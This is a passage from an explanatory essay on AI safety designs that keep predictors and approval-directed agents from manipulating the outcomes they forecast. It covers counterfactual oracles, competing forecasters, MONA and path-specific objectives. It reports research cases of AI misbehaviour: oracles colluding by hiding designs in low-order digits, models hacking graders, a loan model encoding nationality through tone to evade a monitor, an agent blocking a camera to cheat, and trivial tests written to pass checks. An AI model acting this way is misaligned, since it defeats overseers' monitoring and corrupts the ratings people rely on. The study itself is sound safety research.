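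The difficulty is now in learning, because the system has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank from records in which it was never blank. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as exploration, meaning unusual actions that a system takes to learn their effects. Without erasures, he suggests using records of people reading the answer to a different question, since that answer told them nothing about the present one.

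The joiner's assistant might do this with drafts where the screen showed only a delivery forecast, or with ratings from before the display existed. If it has no such records and has always shown the same forecast for the same kind of draft, its prediction for a blank screen is a guess it has no ratings to check against.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also proposes imaginary erasures, in which users ask an AI how likely an event would be if someone immediately deleted the AI's output. The paper warns that if the imagined scenario contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined because its condition is impossible, and every answer can pass as correct. It suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm, without altering that answer. Real erasures avoid undefined probabilities because they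 sometimes happen, so the right answer can be learned from data.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from LawZero, an organisation developing an AI without goals of its own, proposes training the system on a larger family of such questions. Each asks how likely an event would be if the system announced a probability q, with q varying between questions. Good answers would give the whole response function. For the company above, the equivalent is 4.2 + 0.6q, from which an investor can work out both what happens after an announcement of 6 and where the fixed point is. If several forecasts would be correct, the paper suggests choosing between them by a rule that ignores the consequences, such as taking the one that commits least about the future. It calls evaluating these questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues describe the matching rule for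 training, that the effects of the model's published outputs should never shape its updates.

Christiano considered the same shortcut for oversight. A strong enough predictor might forecast what Bob would say if he had been trained as a reviewer, even if no one trains him. To be conservative, Christiano still assumed real reviews, because they give the predictor a concrete experiment to predict.

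### When there is more than one oracle

If an erasure hides one oracle's answer, users may still learn much the same thing by asking another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first oracle would then forecast a world in which users had read the second oracle's answer.

This can happen even if the users are careful. A comment on Dai's post describes several groups that independently build counterfactual oracles, each with its own random device. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the others' answers usually aren't. Suppose two firms forecast the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, each forecast has a separate 1% chance of being erased, and the profit responds in the usual way to whichever forecast is public. When the first firm's forecast is erased, the second firm's forecast has nearly always raised the profit, so the first oracle is trained on the raised figure,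 and vice versa. Both forecasts climb to about 10.4, close to the fixed point of 10.5, even though each oracle is trained only when its own answer is erased. If the firms shared one random device, so that both answers were erased together, both oracles would learn to forecast 6.

In counterfactual oversight, the second oracle could be a chatbot that the joiner consults about a draft while reviewing it. If the chatbot tells her that she would probably like the draft, she has received a forecast after all. This is in tension with Christiano's advice to give reviewers AI assistants. The assistants would have to point out facts and faults without predicting her verdict.

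In 2019 Armstrong described how two oracles could cooperate on purpose. An oracle's score doesn't depend on what happens when people read its answer, so it can use that answer to help another oracle. The answer could include a design for an AI that, once built, would ensure that the other oracle gets a perfect score whenever its answer is hidden. If each oracle does this for the other, both gain. They could put the design in the least significant digits of their answers, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

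Such a trade requires extremely capable oracles that try to maximise their scores and treat each other's choices as linked to their own. An oracle that follows causal decision theory wouldn't begin one, since its answer can't cause the other's. But Armstrong argued that it could be drawn in if the other oracle commits to copying whatever kind of answer it gives and it can foresee this, because cooperating would then cause a better score. His proposed defence is an oracle that works out what the others would do if it gave a harmless default answer, then picks its own best answer while treating their behaviour as fixed, so that it ignores every offer. He thought it would also be safe to run oracles whose scoring periods don't overlap.

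An approval-directed agent's score comes from the cases where someone reads its proposal, so a proposal that compromised the reader would benefit the agent directly, without a partner.

### Protecting the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate the automatic system that scores the hidden answers. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner called this a large assumption, because the score comes from a physical machine and making that machine hard to hack is the same kind of problem as keeping the oracle confined. Dai thought simple precautions would make tampering much less likely. The answer can stay in a sealed memory buffer until the label arrives, and a short program can then measure the distance between the two.

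Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't train a model to hack its grader, and that the worry belongs under inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model pursues the objective its training rewards. Dai then found that question harder than he had expected. One model might try to reduce the real distance between its answer and the label, while another might try to reduce the number the grader outputs. The two behave identically in training unless they get a chance to hack the grader. Even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the label. The designers want a model that predicts as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai called that a rather unnatural kind of agent.

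Counterfactual oversight is more vulnerable here. A simple program can protect the comparison between forecast and rating, but the rating comes from a person who has just read the agent's proposal.

Both designs also need a learner that optimises only for the current case. The answers that people read aren't scored, but they can change the world in which a later answer is hidden and scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle's tasks to be episodic, although one episode can include several questions whose scores are added together. Most commonly used training algorithms optimise one episode at a time, according to Christiano, but not every algorithm does. A commenter called Ofer gave the example of an algorithm that randomises all of a model's parameters after each failure and leaves them unchanged after each success. A model that lasts long under this rule probably behaves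 in ways that help it succeed in later episodes, even though the algorithm checks only the current one.

A company can introduce the same pressure while following the erasure rule exactly. Suppose it scores several predictors only on drafts where the joiner sees no forecast, and at the end of the year keeps the one with the lowest average error. If one joiner has learned from a year of confident forecasts to approve nearly everything, she will do so even when the forecast is hidden. The predictor that made those forecasts will then have a low error, and the company will keep it.

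## Other designs: competing forecasters, restricted answers and ratings given in advance

If a company has two predictors forecast the same joiner's ratings and rewards each only for beating the other, neither gains from having a predictable joiner, because ratings that are easy to predict help both equally.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses this kind of competition to choose actions. For every action open to the assistant, each predictor forecasts the rating the joiner would give if the assistant took it. The assistant picks an action, the joiner rates it, and each predictor's reward is its score for forecasting that rating minus its rivals' average score. The rewards add up to zero, so a predictor can only gain points that the others lose.

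Suppose there are two predictors and the company uses the quadratic rule. If the joiner approves the chosen email with probability q, a predictor that forecasts p against a rival's r has an expected reward of

2(r − q)² − 2(p − q)².

An ordinary quadratic score would also include a penalty of 2q(1 − q) for an unpredictable outcome. Both predictors incur the same penalty, so it cancels. (Boeken and colleagues remove the same term by collecting several ratings under one forecast. Here the rival's score removes it with a single rating.)

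### Why neither predictor hides the better email

The joiner would approve the email to the late supplier with probability 0.7 and the limerick with probability 0.05, and a single predictor scored better by hiding the supplier email. Now suppose two predictors both have the true probabilities. The assistant takes the higher of their two forecasts for each email and sends the email with the highest figure.

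- If both predictors are honest, the assistant sends the supplier email and each expects a reward of zero.
- If both forecast 0% for the supplier email, the assistant sends the limerick and each still expects zero. Either could then earn 0.98 by forecasting 70% for the supplier email, which the assistant would send instead.
- If both forecast 90% for the limerick, the assistant sends it. Either could then earn about 1.45 by forecasting the true 5%, because the rival's 90% would still make the assistant send it.

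Hudson proves the general result for two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities, and for a decision-maker with consistent preferences and a way to break ties. It is an equilibrium for every predictor to forecast honestly, meaning that none gains by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the predictors are honest about the best action and the decision-maker takes it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

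Using only the higher forecast for each email discards information when the predictors disagree. The assistant can average the forecasts instead if there are two predictors, but averaging can fail with three or more because one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others.

The theorem guarantees much less about the emails that the assistant doesn't send. Suppose the joiner would approve a third email with probability 0.6. If one predictor forecasts less than 50% for it, the rival can forecast slightly more than 70%, which makes the assistant send it, and win with the smaller error. This possibility keeps forecasts for the third email between 50% and 70%. It doesn't rule out any forecast between 0% and 70% for the limerick, because a rival that forecast 70% would be off by 65 points, and none of those forecasts is further off.

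The actions must also be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so the forecasts can influence what the diner orders. For the assistant, each exact wording would have to count as a separate action. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a list of actions by repeatedly halving it, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 drafts.

A competing predictor, unlike one paid in shares, has no stake in the joiner's approval. If the company gave both predictors a point whenever she approved, the points would cancel. Hudson's rule can also get an honest forecast of how likely each star rating is, whereas the share rule can get only an honest forecast of the average.

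### The experiment

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that forecast the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker had random preferences and tended to choose the actions whose forecasts best matched them. Training took account of how each forecast changed the decision-maker's choice, so it directly rewarded steering that choice.

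Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. But their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. The errors reinforced each other because training gave a network with a bad forecast for some action an incentive to steer the decision-maker away from it, and little incentive to correct the forecast. Networks that trained against a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures.

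In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. One group competed against slightly different versions of themselves, which Hudson made by randomly disabling parts of the network. These networks stopped steering faster and more completely than networks that were just no longer rewarded for it. The results support the theorem's account of the incentives, but networks this small can't show whether capable predictors would collude.

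### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The rival's score cancels the gain from an easy outcome only if the rival can predict that outcome equally well. Suppose one predictor has access to the true chances, while the other forecasts 50% for the supplier email and 55% for the limerick because it has seen few of either. If the better-informed predictor reports the true chances, the assistant sends the supplier email and that predictor's expected score is 0.08. If it instead forecasts 0% for the supplier email, the rival's 55% makes the assistant send the limerick, and its expected score rises to 0.50. The better-informed predictor therefore gains by steering the joiner towards whatever its rival predicts worst.

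Hudson leaves unequal knowledge as an open problem but considers it less worrying when both predictors are part of the same model. The networks with disabled parts disagreed somewhat but didn't become dishonest. However, they had learned from the same data, so neither had private information, as the joiner's better-informed predictor does.

Collusion is more plausible when the predictors are copies of one model. Two competing predictors can't both gain points, so they can't make the kind of trade that Armstrong described for two oracles. But if each copy expects the other to make the same forecast as it does, each expects a reward of zero for any forecast, honest or not. Any other incentive could then determine their forecasts. A company would create such an incentive if it also replaced models with high absolute error, because both copies would benefit from a predictable joiner.

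Competition doesn't fully solve the problem of displayed forecasts either. Hudson's method uses forecasts conditional on an action, but if the joiner sees a forecast, her rating depends on the forecast as well as the action. Suppose the company displays one predictor's forecast, and the rival sees it before making a hidden forecast. If the first predictor displays 85% to the mildly suggestible joiner, the rival forecasts the resulting 74.5% and wins. The first predictor can avoid a loss only by displaying the honest 70%. With the very suggestible joiner, the first predictor breaks even by displaying 10%, 60% or 90%, so it has no reason to choose one over another.

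Competition between forecasters also leaves the execution route open. If the joiner rates the unrequested oak order after delivery, two honest competing forecasters will both predict 0.9, and the assistant will place the order.

### Giving every action a chance

An older solution needs only one predictor. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) proposed that the decision-maker choose at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen, and then divide the predictor's score by the probability of the chosen action. An action with a 1% chance is chosen about once in a hundred times, but its score is then multiplied by 100, so on average each action contributes its full score however unlikely it was.

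Suppose the assistant sends the email with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time.

| Forecasts | Expected score, unweighted | Expected score, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 70% and 5% | 0.583 | 1.485 |
| Supplier email hidden: 0% and 5% | 0.892 | 0.505 |

The weights make honesty more rewarding than hiding the supplier email, which would otherwise still be worthwhile because the joiner rarely exposes the lie. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know how the decision-maker sets each action's chance of being chosen, as long as they trust that every action has some chance.

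Random choice also tests low forecasts. But, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision-maker sometimes has to take an action that she expects to be worse.

If the randomly chosen action is a limerick, the joiner suffers some embarrassment. But suppose one of the assistant's options is to empty her bank account. If ten thousand joiners' assistants each make a hundred decisions a day, and this option always has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, an average of one joiner a day will lose her money. Lowering the chance further makes the losses rarer but raises the weights. At one in a million, a single score is multiplied by a million, and the company would need about 300 million decisions to collect 300 ratings of the dangerous action. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at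 random.

With competing predictors, the random choice can leave out the dangerous actions. Hudson proves that, under some conditions on how the forecasts affect each action's chance of being chosen, the predictors are honest about every action that might be chosen. The assistant could then choose only among emails with good forecasts and never consider the bank account. A predictor that gave a good email a bad forecast would lose to a rival that forecast it honestly. But if both predictors wrongly believe that the joiner dislikes emails to late suppliers, neither will give such an email a good forecast, and it will stay out of the draw.

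An approval predictor can often avoid the dilemma. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists several alternatives to random choice, including the use of outcomes that people can observe before the decision. The joiner's rating of an unsent draft is one such outcome. The assistant has to take actions at random only if she needs to see their results before she can rate them.

### A forecast of one bit

Alongside their counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it answers a single question with yes or no. The oracle can't write a message that persuades someone to release it, but it can still influence the outcome it is scored on, because people read its answer before that outcome occurs.

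Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on people knowing it. Failing that, the question should be "top answer preserving". If R(o) is the reward for answer o, the condition is that the same answer comes first on both sides of

argmax E[R(o) | the oracle stays silent] = argmax E[R(o)].

The left side is the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had said nothing, and the right side is the answer that scores best once people have reacted to it. The condition fails if the oracle can make an unlikely outcome the most likely one by predicting it.

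An approval predictor could answer "approve" or "reject" instead of giving a probability. Suppose it earns a point for being right. The table gives its chance of being right in two familiar cases. In the first, the very suggestible joiner sees the forecast and treats it as 100% or 0%. In the second, she sees no forecast, but the assistant sends the email promising Friday only if the forecast is "approve", and she gives her verdict that evening. (Her ratings of 0.4 and 0.9 stand for her chances of approving.)

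| Case | "Approve" is right | "Reject" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Display, predictor silent | 70% | 30% |
| Display, forecast shown | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Friday email, predictor silent | 40% | 60% |
| Friday email, assistant acts on forecast | 90% | 60% |

The display meets the condition because "approve" comes first either way. But its lead is less than three points, and a forecast of "reject" would also have been right 92% of the time. A display can therefore meet the condition even when the forecast has a large influence.

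The Friday email fails the condition. If the predictor stays silent, the email stays in drafts and "reject" is the better answer. If the assistant sends the email because of the forecast, the customer's thanks win the joiner over and "approve" becomes the better answer, so even a one-bit forecast can be self-fulfilling.

A one-bit forecast also does little to limit the action, because an assistant can ask for a verdict on one draft after another and use the answers to select a letter. Picking one draft from 1,024 takes ten bits, while specifying a hundred-word letter in which each word could be any of a thousand takes about 1,000 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of the same problem with several oracles. If designers consider five bits safe and ask two oracles for five bits each, the two could each supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, unless someone can check and reward the first half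 before asking for the second.

The restriction therefore has to apply to the actions. If the assistant could send only one of eight standard replies, it couldn't compose one that charms the joiner into a high rating, but it also couldn't answer an unusual complaint. A short list also limits only what the assistant can say. Even if there are only two options, choosing "Place the order" still brings the oak that changes her rating.

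### Approval for a step, given in advance

The execution route closes if the joiner rates an action before the action has any results. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, applies this principle to agents that work through many steps, where an early step can set up a high reward for a later one. The paper cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim.

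Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action for the rewards that come after it as well as for its own. MONA strengthens it only for its own reward, which has two parts:

reward = immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Her estimate accounts for the step's later effects so that the agent's training doesn't have to, but she must not base it on what the step actually led to.

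Suppose the assistant can send the joiner a plain progress report on Monday, which she would rate 0.6, or a flattering one, which she would rate 0.5. The flattery would raise Tuesday's rating from 0.7 to 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two days' ratings, so it favours the flattering report, with a total of 1.4 against 1.3. MONA favours the plain report because it uses only Monday's rating. It also values the unrequested oak order at 0.3, because the reward excludes the rating she gives after delivery.

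Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the present rating, for example by making the overseer think that a step will turn out well. The charming reply that overpromises would score 0.75 under MONA, as it does under random review.

Another group of researchers proposes countering flattery by showing the overseer simulated results before she rates, which might expose the charming reply. For reasons shown in their next experiments, Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the rating and deal with single-step faults in other ways, such as giving overseers better help.

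### What happened in three test environments

In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same step-by-step rewards.

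The second environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

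With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's ratio of debt to income as very low, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had a thin margin that needed careful consideration. The monitor almost never flagged this, and the loan decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and accuracy stayed near the best achievable without that information.

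The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while with MONA it learned to push in one.

Farquhar and colleagues then stopped judging the rewritten application in advance. They gave it to a frozen copy of the loan model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because that led the frozen copy to make the rewarded decision.

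Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much the approval depends on outcomes. At one end, the overseer asks whether the step would help her finish the task herself. At the other, she waits for the real result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. In between, she might delegate the judgment to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. They warn that traders could notice the hidden nationality, foresee the high reward, and bid up the approval without telling her why.

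A predictor that learned from the joiner's recorded ratings would behave like those traders, because it would forecast 0.9 for the oak order even before the delivery. Approval in advance therefore closes the execution route only if the predictor learned from ratings given in advance.

### The price of foresight

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy whose value its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in the program's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. If the overseer's approval equals the true value of each step under the best strategy, MONA doesn't reduce the agent's performance. If it equals the value under an expert's strategy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. With real overseers, there is no guarantee that approval equals either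 value.

Designers also have to choose how much counts as one step. If writing and sending a week's letters is one step, MONA doesn't prevent a scheme that unfolds within that week. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct, but they expected it to become useful for much more capable systems. They also caution that removing the incentive for a scheme doesn't rule it out, since an agent may still take the first step because that step looks good on its own.

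In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independent researcher Heath (2026) used a learned predictor to supply the approval. Heath trained one simple classifier to recognise the intended behaviour in the camera environment and another to recognise cheating. The agent received the difference between their outputs as its approval. The first two rows below come from data that the original researchers released, and the third is Heath's best run with a learned predictor.

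| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is the closest to the situation of an approval-directed agent, which relies on learned approval. It is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to cheat.

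### Leaving one kind of influence out of the score

MONA ignores everything that follows a step unless the overseer foresaw it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a narrower restriction. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent may benefit from its actions' effects on everything else, but its score leaves out whatever it gains by changing the delicate part. If a is an action and Z is the delicate part, the score is

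U(a, Z as it would have been under a default action).

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. If the design treats his position as the delicate part, the agent's score for the short path is calculated as if he were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

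For the joiner, the delicate part could be her standards. Suppose she would rate the unasked order 0.5 if she had the oak in her workshop but still held her earlier standards. The other 0.4 of her later rating comes from having grown used to unasked purchases. Leaving out that 0.4 makes asking first, at 0.8, the better choice, and the assistant still gets credit for any real use she has made of the oak.

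The 0.5 is hard to find. She can't report it, because by the time she has the oak her standards have changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that, beyond a single time step, such effects generally can't be measured by experiment, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. If she has a colleague with her old standards, the colleague could stand in for her.

The paper interprets several earlier proposals as versions of the same idea. One of them, decoupled approval, has the overseer rate a different action from the one the agent took, drawn from the same policy. An action that corrupts the ratings then doesn't favor itself over other actions. But decoupled approval doesn't always break the self-fulfilling loop. In the case of the stranger who wants the password to the joiner's rating log, the expected ratings for complying and refusing would again depend on how often the assistant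 complies, so an assistant that complied more than about 39% of the time would still learn to comply more.

Removing the incentive to influence people also doesn't stop the influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used, where people grow more interested in whatever topics they see. They scored the recommenders as if users' tastes hadn't changed in response to the recommendations. This slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. The method protects people only where unintended influence is harmless, a condition the researchers call stability and consider hard to prove. The joiner's standards may not be stable in this sense, because a month of kept promises could make her more lenient even if the assistant had nothing to gain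 from that.
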